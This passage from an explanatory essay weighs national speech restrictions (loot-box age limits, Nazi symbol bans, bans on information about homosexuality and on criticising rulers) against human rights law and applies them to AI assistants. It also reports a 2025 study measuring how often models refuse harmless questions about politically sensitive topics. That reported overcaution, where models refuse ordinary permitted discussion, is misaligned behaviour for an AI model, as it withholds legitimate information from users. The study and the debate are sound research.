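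| Ban on Nazi symbols | Yes, in Germany | Yes | Only with exceptions |
| Ban on information about homosexuality | Often too vague | No, because it discriminates | No |
| Ban on criticising a ruler | Often too vague | No | No |

An age limit on loot boxes barely restricts expression, because it mainly restricts a sale. Protecting children is a legitimate aim, and adults can still buy loot boxes. The limit's necessity is hardest to defend, because the evidence of harm is disputed and there are milder measures, such as South Korea's requirement to disclose the odds. Brazil's limit of 18 is therefore harder to justify than Australia's advice to parents. An assistant should still follow such a limit, but only to the extent the law requires. It should not help a child get around it, but it can explain to the child how loot boxes work and why they can be a bad deal.

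**Nazi symbols.** Article 20 of the covenant requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. A swastika on a rally banner may be part of such advocacy, but a ban without exceptions would go too far because it would also cover history lessons. German law has exceptions for art and teaching, though the authorities did not apply them to games until 2018. The German edition of *Wolfenstein II* (2017), a game about killing Nazis, therefore had no swastikas and showed Hitler without his moustache. In Germany, an assistant should refuse to design a swastika flyer for a rally but help a pupil identify the symbols in an old photograph.

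Laws against Holocaust denial are more contentious. The committee considers it incompatible with the covenant to punish people merely for their opinions about historical facts. But in 1996 it accepted a French conviction for Holocaust denial because the statements could strengthen antisemitism, and the European court has repeatedly let such convictions stand. An assistant should tell the truth about the Holocaust in every country, which lets it avoid most of this dispute.

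**Information about homosexuality.** Governments that ban this information usually say they are protecting children's morals, as Britain did in *Handyside*. In 1982, the committee accepted a similar argument from Finland, whose state-controlled broadcaster had censored programmes about homosexuality. It said that morals differed widely and that national authorities needed some discretion. By 2012, it had changed its approach and ruled against Russia, which had fined a woman for displaying posters about homosexuality near a school. A law discriminates, whatever its stated aim, if it lets a teenager read about a man marrying a woman but not about two women marrying. Such a law can also keep people from learning about HIV or where to get help after an assault.

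The European court reached a similar result in a 2023 case that resembles a dispute over a game rating. Lithuania had required a book of fairy tales, some about same-sex couples, to carry a warning that it could harm children under 14. The court ruled unanimously that this violated freedom of expression. Even a mild age label can therefore be unlawful if it warns about the existence of gay people. A developer that keeps a table of national age thresholds should let countries set different ages for explicit sex, but should not include a threshold for homosexuality.

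The committee says that heads of state may legitimately be criticised, and that insulting a public figure does not by itself justify a penalty. It adds that punishing a media outlet or journalist solely for criticising the government can never be necessary. Rulers may still have the ordinary protection against defamation. An assistant should refuse to invent a story about a king taking bribes, as it should with anyone else, but be free to list his failed policies.

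### Whose values does a rule express?

Supporters of a local rule often say it expresses the values of the country's people. This claim is more believable when people can criticise the rule in public and vote for politicians who would change it. Australia's rule on drug rewards in games meets this standard, since journalists mock it and the government is reviewing it.

A ban on criticising the ruler makes it hard to tell whether people support the ban, because their silence could mean agreement or fear. When Facebook blocked a group that criticised Thailand's king, the group had a million members. This shows that not all Thais agreed with the law, though it doesn't show what most of them thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a broader criticism, that anthropologists have wrongly treated cultures as uniform and static when most contain many dissenters.

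Sometimes the majority does support a restriction. In many countries, most people would probably vote to ban telling teenagers about homosexuality. The ban would hardly affect them, but a gay teenager may lose their only private source of advice. The judges in *Handyside* valued national authorities' close contact with public opinion, but that contact does little to protect a minority that public opinion is against.

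Conversations with an AI system are private, which strengthens the minority's case. People who dislike a billboard have to walk past it, but they never see the answers an assistant gives someone else. They object to what another person may read. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called these external preferences, and argued that counting them can deny people equal treatment. The earlier formula for dissatisfaction with a policy counts them like any other preference, so it can make a national ban look better than it should. If the formula counted only people's preferences about the answers they receive themselves, most of the case for the ban would disappear. People who want a stricter assistant for themselves or their young children could still choose one.

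If a company obeys such a ban anyway, it still has duties to the people the ban harms. Its assistant should give a notice like the one OpenAI promises, and should not replace the missing information with a falsehood, such as that homosexuality is a disease. The company should also store as little as possible of any conversation that could put the user in danger.

### Do refusals protect people or governments?

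AI systems sometimes avoid political subjects even when no law requires it. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish refusals that prevent harm from refusals that amount to political censorship. They built 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets withheld or removed in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. The other half came from a list of topics sensitive in China, which an AI model had adapted to other countries.

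The researchers gave each prompt to seven models. They then extracted the prompt's topics and asked only, "Can you answer questions about [topics]?" This second question contains nothing harmful, so the researchers counted a refusal to answer it as censorship. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | Refused the original prompt | Refused the question about the topic |
|---|---|---|
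| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled version) | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |

Most models' refusals largely disappeared when the prompt only named the topic, which suggests that the models had been reacting to the wording or the specific request. Nearly half of the distilled DeepSeek model's refusals remained. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B is unreliable because the researchers excluded the 87% of its replies to the second question that were irrelevant or nonsensical. Outright refusals made up only 3.5% of all its replies.

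The method can detect that a model avoids a topic, but it can't show why. A clumsy safety rule and a government's demand could produce the same refusal. Lack of knowledge can also look like censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of answers about political figures, found that some apparent refusals were answers in which the model said it didn't know the person. Even that answer is ambiguous, since a model might invent facts about one politician and be more careful about another.

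Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured only refusals, not slanted or incomplete answers. A chatbot that answered every question in line with a monarchy's views, as the UAE reportedly wanted from its version of ChatGPT, would get a perfect score.

The results by country are hard to interpret. The models refused prompts about China and Russia most often and prompts about the United States and France least often. Yet the researchers conclude that refusals do not differ across countries, apparently because a model that refused often for one country also did so for the others. That shows consistent differences between models, but the gap between countries remains. The gap could come from the prompts, if the model that adapted them wrote harsher ones about some countries.

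A developer could run a cleaner test by changing only the leader's name in a request. If its model will write a satirical poem about the French president but not the Chinese president, preventing harm is unlikely to be the reason for the refusal.

### A company without a mandate

The main objection is that a foreign company has no mandate to overrule national law. Brazilians can vote out the politicians who set their age limits, but not OpenAI's policy team. The Human Rights Committee's test is meant for states and the bodies that supervise them, so a company that applies it to a statute is judging a law that affects its own business. A company that disregards a censorship law on principle might later also claim a principled reason to disregard a privacy law. Some countries have not accepted the covenant, including China, which has signed but not ratified it, and the UAE, which has done neither.

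This objection is convincing for most rules. If a country has chosen a rule openly and it plausibly passes the test, a foreign company should follow it even if its staff think the rule is silly. The company should also leave close cases to the country, such as whether 16 is the right age for loot boxes.

The objection is much weaker for a ban on criticising the ruler. A government's mandate depends on people being free to hear the case against it, so a government that prevents them from hearing it can't convincingly claim their consent. Its lack of a mandate is also a reason for an AI system not to do more for it than the law requires.

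A company that disagrees with a law can challenge it or interpret it narrowly, as Kaye recommends, or stop offering the product in that country, all without breaking the law. Leaving lets the company avoid complying with a law it disagrees with, but it also takes the assistant away from the dissidents and minorities the company is worried about.

Staying in a country is much harder to defend if its government wants the company to deceive or endanger its users. An assistant that declines to discuss a massacre, and tells the user that the law prevents it, leaves the user free to look elsewhere. But if the law requires the assistant to deny that the massacre happened, or the company to report everyone who asks about it, the company should refuse and accept being blocked.
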